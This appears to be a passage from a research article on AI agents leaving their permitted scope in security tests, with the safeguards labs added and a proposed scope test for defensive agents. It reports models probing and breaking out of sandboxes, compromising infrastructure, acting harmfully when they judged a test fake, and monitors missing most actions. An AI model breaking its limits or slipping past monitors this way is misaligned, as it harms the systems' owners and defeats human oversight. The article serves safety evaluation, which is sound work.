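AISI is adding finer internet access controls to its simulated networks, and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It will also check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. OpenAI has isolated its test machines more strictly and now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents without authority.

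Anthropic has set requirements for outside testers who run its unreleased models without safeguards, built monitors that block attempts to leave a sandbox, and added tests that can only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 simulated runs of a hacking task like this, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

That is a real improvement, but the developer measured it in its own test. The test software is also designed to provoke bad behavior, which probably raises the rates. The newer models caused severe harm only when they had correctly identified the environment as fake.

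Little has been published since. AISI posted an update on its security changes on 1 October and an investigation of Mythos 5's behavior on 23 October, but as of 25 November its blog listed no new measurement of how often agents leave their scope. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks.

### From attackers to defenders

None of these agents was defending a network. Neither the developers' incident reports nor AISI's blog includes a scope test of a defensive agent. The closest test, *OpenSec*, measured whether models acted on too little evidence, not whether they acted outside the systems assigned to them.

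Most of these agents had orders to break into systems, no classifiers and very hard tasks, and some worked for more than a day, so the rates above don't estimate how often a hospital's agent would leave its scope. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ordinary safeguards, in this case the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT.

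A hundredfold drop in how often an agent leaves its scope may not be enough if the agent works all day. In an invented example, safeguards cut the rate from 20% of incidents to 0.2%. An agent that handles 50 incidents a day would still leave its scope about once every ten days.

Some of the causes could also affect a defensive agent. Anthropic gave its models ordinary software, data and system administration tasks that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Evidently, an agent may push past a limit even when nobody has ordered it to attack. A defensive agent can also face a task it can't finish within its scope, such as stopping an infection that keeps returning from a contractor's machine outside that scope.

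A defensive agent may also find it easier to leave its scope. OpenAI's agents had to find flaws in their barriers, but a defensive agent whose administrator password gives it too much access can leave its scope with an ordinary command. Classifiers that look for hacking may miss this, because disabling the wrong clinic's accounts looks like routine administration. Similarly, one of Anthropic's monitors would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions, possibly because the run looked so much like a normal exercise.

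A useful scope test would give the agent a network to defend, its normal safeguards and a written permission. Some of the attacks should come from machines outside that permission, so that the agent can't fix everything within its scope. The testers should count attempts that a barrier blocked as well as those that succeeded, because a blocked attempt shows what the agent would do if the barrier failed. They would also need many runs. If every run is clean, the number needed to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$ is

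$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a rate of one in 1,000, that is about 3,000 independent runs, or roughly 25 times as many as AISI ran in July.
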